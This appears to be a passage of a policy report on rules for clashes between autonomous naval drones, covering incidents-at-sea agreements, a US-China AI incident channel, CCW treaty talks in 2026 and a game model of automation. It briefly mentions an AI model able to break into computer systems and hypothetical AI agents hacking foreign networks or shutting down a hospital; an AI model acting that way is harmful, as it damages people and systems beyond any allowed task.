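| Orange box | No effect on the clash; better evidence | No effect on the clash; better evidence | Disputes about what happened |
| Bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons | No effect | No effect | Harm to civilians and surrendering soldiers |
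| Human control over nuclear launch | No effect | No effect | Automated nuclear use |

Only the first two rules can stop the chain after the fleets have met, and either navy could adopt them alone. The first-blow rule is the better of the two for underwater drones because it still works when they are out of contact. Leys expects little from outside enforcement. He hopes states will accept his rules out of self-interest, since an unwanted war would harm them far more than losing a few drones.

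That hope is reasonable for a navy with a large swarm and little to lose from waiting. It is less reasonable for a navy that has only a few expensive drones or expects a massive first strike. Such a navy might accept the rule if it knew that its rival had done the same, but the rule is written into the software, and neither side can see the other's software from outside.

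## Proposed agreements for handling incidents between adversaries

Many proposals cover encounters between rival forces rather than the weapons themselves, because navies can observe how each other's craft behave but cannot read each other's software. Their premise is that rival forces will sometimes collide with, jam or shoot at each other, so the two sides should agree beforehand on how to behave, how to interpret each other's behaviour and how to end an incident. Such agreements are confidence-building measures, which usually take the form of information exchanges, inspections, "rules of the road" for military operations or limits on those operations.

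### The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other on purpose and aircraft flew mock attacks on ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Four years later the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. According to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, and Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, its main rules are:

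- Ships stay well clear of each other, and a ship watching another keeps far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Ships do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and do not launch objects towards the other side's ships.
- Ships signal their intentions with internationally recognised or mutually agreed signals.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities.
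- The navies report incidents to each other through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident between them. The US Navy later wrote in an instruction, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that the agreement had "greatly reduced friction". Relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972, so the agreement probably does not deserve all the credit. It also did not end such incidents completely, and Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

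The annual meetings may have mattered as much as the rules. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the US Navy considered postponing the 1980 meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a series of incidents around the American ship *Harlan County*. A legal adviser objected that it was the place to seek redress for such violations, and the meeting went ahead. John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a recurring kind of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

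Discussing incidents afterwards suits drones fairly well, because they repeat their programmed responses. If State A complained that State B's drones fired missiles in response to warning shots, State B could change the whole fleet's behaviour by changing one instruction. But an incident could escalate before the two navies had a chance to discuss it.

The agreement also set no minimum distances. The Soviet Union wanted them, but the US Navy preferred general standards of conduct. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, suggests reconsidering minimum distances for encounters involving aircraft, partly because radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure. The case is stronger for machines, because "stay 500 metres away" is much easier to program than "use caution". A rival could exploit a fixed limit by hovering at 501 metres, but both sides would know that this was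 allowed.

### The 2014 code and its assumption of a crew

In April 2014, navies of the Western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which is not legally binding. The Code lists actions that a "prudent commander" would generally avoid, such as pointing fire-control radars or discharging weapons towards another vessel. It also sets out radio frequencies and standard phrases. *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019) reproduces the text in English and Japanese.

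There is less evidence of the code's effect than of the 1972 agreement's. An American admiral called the code a success after a US warship and a Chinese frigate used it in the South China Sea, according to U.S. Pacific Command. In 2015, American officials told reporters that the code and related accords had helped prevent any repeat of the worst recent encounters (Marine Link). But *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites later occasions when Chinese warships came dangerously close to American ones.

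The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea and a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China both assume that ships have crews on board. Under the code, ships should send voice messages in English, and a disabled ship should sound its whistle and hoist two black balls. A draft obtained by Reuters and described in gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* also told navies to fire green, yellow and red flares in different situations. The code's definition of naval aircraft includes uncrewed ones, but *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) concludes that the code does not cover uncrewed vessels. The memorandum has the same gap. It tells commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge but gives no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its communications.

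The table applies these rules to the drones case as if they covered underwater drones. It also draws on a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities (United Nations, 1990).

| Step | What the rules ask of crews | Difficulty with drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approach and sonar | Watch from a safe distance (1972) | No rule restricts the use of sonar |
| 2. Jamming | Tell the source of the interference and ask it to investigate (2014) | The drones may share no language or channel |
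| 3. Warning shots | Do not fire towards the other side's vessels (1972 and 2014) | The drones' instructions would have to include the rule |
| 4. Missiles | End the incident without force (1989) | Nobody is present to negotiate |

The rule on jamming was written for interference with command systems rather than sensors such as sonar, but the same procedure would work for both. The rule is the most useful entry in the table because it gives State A an alternative to shooting. A crew that noticed interference would report it and wait for a reply, but State A's drones fired because their designers had given them no equivalent step.

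### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous craft operate, mainly at sea and in the air. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult through military channels and perhaps run a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement need not be binding, but states would need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

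Ideally, breaking a rule would harm the state that broke it. A driver who switches from the agreed side of the road, for example, is likely to crash. A rule that drones pass each other on a particular side would be largely self-enforcing for the same reason, but a rule against jamming would not, because the jammer gains something by breaking it.

Horowitz and Scharre add that a state could act alone by announcing, for example, that its autonomous ships will fire back if anyone fires at them. State B's drones already behaved this way, but nobody had told State A. If State B had announced this and made clear that a shot intended to miss counted as an attack, State A's designers would have known that a warning shot could start a battle.

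State A would still have to believe the announcement. Horowitz and Scharre point out that other states can observe a drone's behaviour even though they cannot inspect its code. This is true of everyday behaviour, such as speed and distance, but the 2024 CNAS report lists a drone's response to an attack, and whether it is acting autonomously at all, among the things that a rival cannot readily verify. State A could check how State B's drones respond to gunfire only by shooting near them, which the agreement should prevent. Rules about routine encounters, such as backing away when another drone signals, are therefore easier to trust.

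The two CNAS reports and Shugart suggest several more specific measures:

**Marking.** Paint, lights or radio broadcasts could show how autonomous a craft is. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a marking that others trust but misunderstand may be worse than none. Paint and lights are of little use underwater, and a drone that signalled by sound would reveal its position.

An agreement could include signals that machines can read. The US and Soviet navies used short codes. In one set described by FAS, "ZL3" meant that a ship had received a signal but not understood it. A drone could handle such codes more easily than spoken English. If State A's drones had been able to send an agreed code for "you are jamming me", State B could have programmed its drones to stop jamming when they received it. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, the 1998 maritime agreement between the United States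 and China left out the US-Soviet signalling system, so the US and Chinese navies would have to add one.

**Keep-out areas.** States could bar autonomous craft from a demilitarised zone or a busy air route. However, states often dispute the ownership of the areas where a clash is most likely, and a government may fear that staying out would weaken its claim. Shugart therefore does not expect permanent zones, but thinks that in a crisis either military could announce areas where its drones would operate unarmed. If State B had done this off State A's coast, the encounter would have ended with the warning shots.

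**Notice of lost control.** Shugart wants an agreed way for a state to report that a drone has "gone rogue". This would help in Deeks's malfunction scenario if the navy noticed the fault in time. It would not help in the drones case, where no control was lost.

**Shared test standards.** States could agree on what counts as adequate testing, or publish their test procedures without the results. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that this might make an enemy's weapons more effective as well as safer. A shared standard would prevent the drones case only if it required testing encounters with foreign drones.

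The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has a project on confidence-building measures for AI. Its first report, Puscas's *AI and International Security*, maps the risks, from technical failure and hacking to miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. The report proposes no measures because UNIDIR left those to a second phase of discussions with governments and others.

These measures cannot stop a government that wants to escalate, though they may limit the damage. Agreements restricting weapons along the disputed border between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but the soldiers mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, which probably saved lives. Similar agreements might work at sea. If both navies had agreed to keep missiles off their patrol drones, State A might have lost a few craft to ramming instead of its whole group.

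### What states had agreed by the end of 2026

The autonomous incidents agreement was still a proposal in 2026, when Horowitz repeated it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Governments have made more progress on general statements about AI.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, which is not binding, states should test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. State B's drones behaved as their makers intended, so State B might not have used such an off-switch even if it worked perfectly.

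One of the REAIM international summits on responsible military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, signed a non-binding set of principles. The United States and China did not. Both initiatives mostly concern how each state manages its own systems, and neither gives two hostile navies a procedure to follow when their drones meet.

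The United States and China have been negotiating directly, on and off. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments returned to the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both with its ability to break into computer systems.

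On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that he did not explain how it would work. After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments made written commitments, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Each text announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text refers to "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two sides were to meet for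 the dialogue by November.

Neither text defines an incident or specifies who would answer a call or how quickly. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

It is also doubtful whether the planned channel would cover the drones case. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or accidentally shutting down a hospital. They add that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. State B's drones followed fixed instructions and may have contained no AI in this sense. An official could reasonably decide that their clash with State A's drones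 was a naval matter. The existing maritime agreements between the two countries seem better suited to such incidents, once they cover uncrewed vessels.

### Whether a hotline helps when an exchange lasts seconds

If the drones go from jamming to missiles in 40 seconds, no official can call the other side in time. Officials can still use a hotline to stop the next round, which poses most of the danger. State A's government will probably take hours or days to decide how to respond, and both navies may have other drones at sea with the same instructions.

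The relevant speed is therefore that of the governments. Under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures for Europe, a state worried about another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation and must receive one within 48 hours. It can then ask for a meeting within another 48 hours. This timetable would be too slow to help during the clash but might be fast enough before a retaliatory strike.

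A call helps only if State A knows whom to call. Its drones met unknown craft, and both the drones and the craft are now on the seabed. If State B had given prior notice that it operated armed drones in those waters, even without exact positions, State A would know whom to call.

On the call, State B could give the time and place of the clash, say that nobody ordered it and promise to suspend its drones' instruction to return fire. But the suspension may not take effect at once. If the drones surface for messages every 12 hours, at times spread evenly across the fleet, the new order will take 6 hours on average to reach a drone and up to 12 to reach the last one. State B should explain this delay, because State A would otherwise take another clash five hours later as proof of bad faith.

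An incident channel also depends on the other side answering. Shugart writes that Beijing has often treated military links as a reward for good American behaviour, and has rebuffed attempts to restore them when relations were poor. He thinks Chinese officials deliberately let the risk seem higher to discourage American operations nearby. If he is right, a channel is least likely to work when the two countries most need it. The annual US-Soviet meetings suggest a partial remedy. Naval officers on both sides got into the habit of discussing violations there, and they kept doing so even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

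Slower contact can also help. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for 11 days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The two militaries later discussed the collision under their 1998 maritime agreement. They never agreed on whether American planes had a right to fly there, but neither side used force over the incident.

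### "Machine error" as an excuse

During such a call, State B would be tempted to blame its machines. Doing so might calm the crisis by giving State A's leaders a reason to hold back, but it would not normally free State B from legal responsibility.

A state could attack on purpose and then blame a malfunction. Horowitz and Scharre note that a government whose forces come under fire from an autonomous system may not know whether the shot was a deliberate signal or an accident. Human crews create the same uncertainty because they sometimes disobey orders. But crew members can be questioned or come forward themselves, which makes a false story harder to maintain. With drones, the attacker may hold the only records of what happened.

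Nobody seems to have tested directly which effect is stronger. It probably depends on what a state must give up to make the excuse. Suppose 1 in 10 such sinkings is deliberate. An innocent state and a guilty one will both say "machine error", so the victim learns nothing from the claim alone, and the chance that the attack was deliberate is still 10 per cent.

Suppose the victim asks the other state to withdraw its drones from the area for a month. If 90 per cent of innocent states would agree but only 30 per cent of guilty ones, the chance that the sinking was deliberate falls to about 4 per cent if the state agrees and rises to about 44 per cent if it refuses. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a guilty state would lose more by agreeing than an innocent one would. A request to share logs could serve the same purpose.

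Withdrawal would not expose every deception. An attacker that wanted to destroy one particular group of drones could do so, apologise and leave. The excuse would be much weaker a second time. If State B says that its drones fired because of a fault and then sends them back to sea unchanged, it has knowingly accepted the risk of another sinking, whether or not the first was an accident. An incidents agreement could therefore require a state that blames a malfunction to keep all drones of that model in port until it has explained the fault and shown what it changed. A government could still use the excuse once to end a crisis, but having to keep the drones in port should discourage it from planning to do so.

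## Why states have not agreed on new rules

Rival navies could adopt many of these limits and incident rules alone or in pairs. Many governments also want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed to negotiate a treaty.

### The Geneva talks and their outcome in 2026

In 2013 CCW members agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, who met three times between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's review conference, held about every five years to decide on future work, then set up the formal expert group. In 2018 only 26 of the 88 participants wanted a complete ban, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018).

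At the next review conference, in December 2021, states could not agree to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. In 2023 the members gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group adopted those elements in September 2026, ten weeks before the Seventh Review Conference.

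Governments had very different plans for the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. They wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027, Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

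The conference opened on 16 November and ended on 21 November, a few hours late. It gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The members kept Schialer's two-year period but dropped his commitment to a protocol. The conference president told reporters, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

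Drafting a text by consensus involves much the same bargaining whatever diplomats call it, so the change of verb may matter less than the unresolved question of the text's legal form. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

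Khaama Press reported that about 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters halfway through the week in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

### Votes in the General Assembly

On 29 October, less than three weeks before the conference, the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution urging negotiations. All UN members sit on this committee, which discusses disarmament. The ICRC cites the 163 votes in favour as evidence of demand for a treaty. According to Excélsior, the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained.

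The committee has approved a resolution on these weapons every year since 2023. The earlier figures in the table come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
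|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | States' views and a report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The number of states in favour has hardly changed, but they are now asking for much more than a report. The opponents have also changed. India voted against the resolution in 2023 but not in 2026. The United States, which neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2023, voted against in 2026.

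A vote for negotiations does not commit a government to accept the result, and some of the 163 states in favour may want only mild rules. More than 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW, which partly explains why the total in New York is so much higher than the roughly 100 supporters in Geneva.

### What the governments want

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons could lead to unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks, and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. In a joint statement before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups urged states to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people, according to A News. Some governments object on moral grounds, however well the technology works. Egypt's representative told the First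 Committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control a decision to kill.

Other governments consider existing law sufficient. Russia's foreign ministry took this position in 2018, and some states repeated it at the 2026 conference. The argument is that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. A commander who may not bomb a village from an aircraft may not bomb it with an autonomous drone either, so a new treaty might add little except limits on lawful attacks. This argument is reasonable for targeting, although the ICRC disputes it. It is much weaker for escalation, because both states in the drones case could obey humanitarian law and still start a fight. However, the treaty most supporters have in mind would not deal with that case either.

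Russia also objects to moving the talks. According to UN General Assembly records, it told the First Committee in 2023 that the CCW expert group was the "only and best forum" for the subject and accused the resolution's sponsors of undermining the group. The group works by consensus, so Russia can block a decision there. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, gives another explanation, that Russia and other leading developers, including the United States, want more freedom to build these weapons.

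The United States has preferred voluntary commitments for some time. In 2021 it proposed a code of conduct, but it found little support. Human Rights Watch objected that voluntary measures would allow widespread use of the weapons. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report, quotes diplomats who said the American delegates sought a compromise in 2026 and who accused Russia of deliberate obstruction.

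China's position is ambiguous. In 2021 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", and it seemed open to a new protocol at the 2026 conference, three weeks after abstaining in New York. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls the ambiguity calculated. China can easily remain ambiguous because, while Russia and the United States resist a treaty, it does not have to say when conditions will be mature.

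India was one of the four states that Human Rights Watch blamed for the failure in 2021, and it opposed the 2023 resolution. In 2026 it did not vote against negotiations, which may show that its position has softened, but this is still far from supporting a treaty.

The positions of Europe's military powers are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany, along with Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, among the states that wanted a non-binding agreement. Yet it also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. In October, France and 49 other countries had called human control over the use of force urgent. A government can consider human control urgent and still prefer a non-binding promise to a legal duty.

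### The consensus rule

Any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision by objecting. If each had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. This calculation is only illustrative, because real objections are not random.

A member can also use the rule to hold up procedural decisions. In 2024 Russia would confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if the others restricted the role of observers, so the members met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2026 procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how members apply the convention.

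A CCW protocol binds only the members that accept it, so a state that opposes one could let the others adopt it and stay out. The state may still have reason to block the protocol, because it would set a standard that other governments could use to criticise the state and that its allies might adopt.

One advantage of consensus is that the states with the most advanced weapons would have helped to write any protocol the members agreed on, and would find it awkward to ignore. But Antena 3 notes that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. (Its 2003 protocol deals with explosives left behind after fighting.) The new mandate also requires consensus, so the governments that refused to negotiate a binding protocol in 2026 can block one in 2028.

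### No clear forum for escalation

The CCW exists to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. State B's missiles did neither, because they sank uncrewed naval craft in empty water. A News reports that the expert group's new mandate is to work on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, "alongside other possible measures". A delegation could propose incident rules as one of those measures, but it would be asking humanitarian lawyers and arms diplomats to take up a question about the UN Charter.

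The General Assembly has a broader remit than the CCW. Its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons expressed concern about miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and escalation, and the draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), referred to international law, including the Charter. However, the resolution sent the work back to the CCW, whose mandate covers few of these issues.

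The Assembly has a separate series of resolutions on military AI and international peace and security, which includes unplanned clashes. It adopted one in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva, where states can discuss proposals but have no mandate to draft rules.

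Because of this division of labour, a diplomat who raises the drones case in the CCW may be told that it concerns the resort to force and belongs in another forum. The same diplomat can discuss it freely in the Assembly's informal exchanges, but those exchanges cannot produce a treaty text.

### Disputed definitions

The expert group made progress in September by agreeing on a definition, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the agreement a first step towards treaty talks. But it did not end the argument, because a definition also determines which existing weapons a treaty would affect.

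Lundgren and Wood distinguish a "standard" view of autonomous weapons from a "demanding" one. The standard view, which the United States and the ICRC share, is broad enough to cover even landmines. The demanding view requires much more sophisticated abilities. For example, a 2017 British military document defined autonomous systems as capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". It also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served the political purpose of supporting that statement.

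Neither fleet in the drones case would count as autonomous under the British definition, because the drones only followed fixed instructions. A treaty that used this definition could ban all autonomous weapons and still not cover either fleet. The broader standard definition includes State B's drones, but it also includes the Phalanx guns on warships, which no navy is likely to give up. Governments that use the broader definition therefore also need to agree on which of these weapons to ban and which only to regulate.

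Lundgren and Wood object that the expert group's test, whether a weapon can attack in a way that causes deaths, is still too broad, because a system that shoots down missiles can kill people when debris falls on a town. The test is also hard to apply to drones that fight only other drones, and two navies might disagree about whether such a drone is lethal until one of its missiles hits a crewed ship.

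### Software that inspectors cannot count

Missile treaties have been easier to verify than rules on military algorithms would be, partly because missiles are large objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's forces destroy the missiles. A drone that waits for an officer's approval before firing can look exactly like one that does not. Inspectors would need to see the code, and a navy that showed it to them would reveal thresholds an enemy could exploit. The navy could also install different code as soon as the inspectors left.

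Cryptography offers a partial remedy. Before deployment, State B could give State A a fingerprint of its drones' software, a short number computed from the code by a standard procedure. The number would not reveal the code. If the drones later clashed with State A's, State B could show the code to a neutral expert, who would recompute the number. A match would prove that State B had not rewritten the code after the clash, but not that the drones had been running it. Tamper-resistant hardware could record which program each drone loaded, but then State A would have to trust hardware that State B controlled.

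Physical limits are easier to check than limits on software. A rival can count ships in a port or notice drones in a prohibited zone, so states may find it easier to agree on where drones go than on how their software controls firing.

### The advantage of speed

Even a government that is worried about accidents may not want its drones to wait for an officer if the rival's drones do not. A simple game shows how this can trap two navies. Each chooses between restraint, which means keeping an officer in the decision to fire, and automation, which means letting its drones fire by themselves. The payoffs depend on three quantities, in arbitrary units:

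- *s* is the advantage of being the only side to automate, and the other side loses the same amount.
- *d* is the expected cost to each side of accidental fighting if only one side automates.
- *c* is that cost if both automate. It is higher because the two systems can provoke each other.

Suppose *s* is 4, *d* is 1 and *c* is 3. If only State A automates, it gets 4 − 1 = 3, and State B gets −4 − 1 = −5. If both automate, neither is faster, and each gets −3. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

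| | State B shows restraint | State B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A shows restraint** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **State A automates** | 3, −5 | −3, −3 |

If State B shows restraint, State A gets a payoff of 3 by automating and 0 by holding back. If State B automates, State A gets −3 by automating and −5 by holding back. State A therefore does better by automating whatever State B does, and the same is true for State B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states automate and get −3 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get from mutual restraint.

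The dilemma arises when *s* is greater than both *d* and *c* − *d*. If *s* is smaller than both, each navy does better to hold back, even if its rival automates. Speed may be worth little on a slow underwater patrol, which would favor holding back. However, automation also lets a drone fight after losing contact with its commanders, and underwater that may be worth more than speed.

Between these two cases, a navy's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose *s* is 1.5, *d* is 2 and *c* is 3, so that one automated fleet is nearly as dangerous as two. If State B holds back, State A gets 0 by doing the same and −0.5 by automating. If State B automates, State A gets −3.5 by holding back and −3 by automating. State A should hold back if it thinks State B is more likely than not to do so. Reliable information about each other's plans could be enough to keep both navies restrained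 without penalties.

In the dilemma, information helps only if it changes what a state can gain by cheating. Suppose both states promise restraint, and inspectors have a probability *q* of detecting secret automation before it brings any advantage. If they detect it, the other state automates too. Cheating yields 3 if it succeeds and −3 if inspectors detect it in time, an average of 3 − 6*q*. Honest restraint yields 0, so a state gains by cheating only if *q* is below one half. If speed were worth 10 instead of 4, successful cheating would yield 9, and *q* would have to be at least 75 per cent to remove the incentive to cheat.

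Slow detection also weakens an agreement. If a state gains 3 units a year by cheating until its rival finds out, and each side then loses 3 units a year, a state that cheats undetected for five years is better off for the first ten. A government that plans only as far as the next election might accept that. Software is poorly suited to such an agreement because cheating is hard to detect and quick to start.

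These numbers are invented, and real governments do not know their own payoffs, let alone their rival's. A navy might also overestimate *s*, because suppliers and officers who favour automation have reasons to promise a decisive advantage. If both did, they could automate even though neither would gain much from being first.

States could also allow automation but make it less dangerous. If both navies programmed their drones to absorb the first attack, *c* might fall from 3 to 1. Both would probably still automate, but each would lose 1 instead of 3. The military powers would give up less under such an agreement than under a ban, so it may be easier to reach.

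### Routes outside the CCW

If the expert group fails to agree by 2028, or if supporters of a treaty lose patience sooner, they have other routes.

| Route | Who can block it | Main gain | Loss if major military powers stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Any member | Military powers help to write it | It leaves their own weapons unregulated |
| Separate treaty | Nobody outside the talks | Stronger rules | It binds mainly states with few such weapons |
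| General Assembly | A majority of voting states | All UN members take part, and the talks can cover the Charter | Resolutions create pressure but no treaty duties |
| Bilateral deal | Either government | Covers two fleets that actually meet | No deal between them is possible |

Governments that could not get strong enough rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons negotiated separate treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch recommended the same route for autonomous weapons in 2021. Participating states could write strict rules without needing Russia or the United States to agree. They could also influence states that did not join to some extent, for example by refusing to buy banned weapons or to host an ally's banned weapons.

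The landmine treaty also shows the limits of this approach. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they feared a Russian attack. The decisions to leave fit the game fairly well, because State A's payoff would fall from −3 to −5 if it joined a strict treaty and State B did not. A treaty without the major powers is therefore more likely to last if its limits also benefit a state that adopts them alone, as the first-blow rule might.

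The Arms Control Association explains that supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority vote. The Assembly could convene negotiations itself. It set a precedent in 2013 when it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a UN conference. An Assembly process could also cover both humanitarian law and the UN Charter's rules on force, if its sponsors wrote a broad enough mandate.

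A majority of states can adopt a text that the relevant governments reject, but it cannot make a treaty bind states that do not join it. A government may also oppose a resolution containing a limit it has already accepted in its own statements. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although they had promised in 2022 to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, so their votes do not show that they had changed their minds about human control.

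Two rivals can negotiate a bilateral deal without the other 126 members of the CCW, set rules for the waters where their drones meet, and make each concession depend on the other side's behaviour. The talks between the United States and China on an AI incident channel are a start, although neither government has said whether the channel would cover naval drones. Such a deal could prevent clashes between American and Chinese craft even if Russia stayed out.

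A bilateral agreement covers only one pair of states, so six navies would need 15 separate agreements, and their drones would have to identify whose craft they had met before applying the right rules. Two governments might also agree to let their drones exchange fire in a strait as long as neither fleet entered the other's territorial sea, which could endanger a third state's ferry that has to cross the strait.
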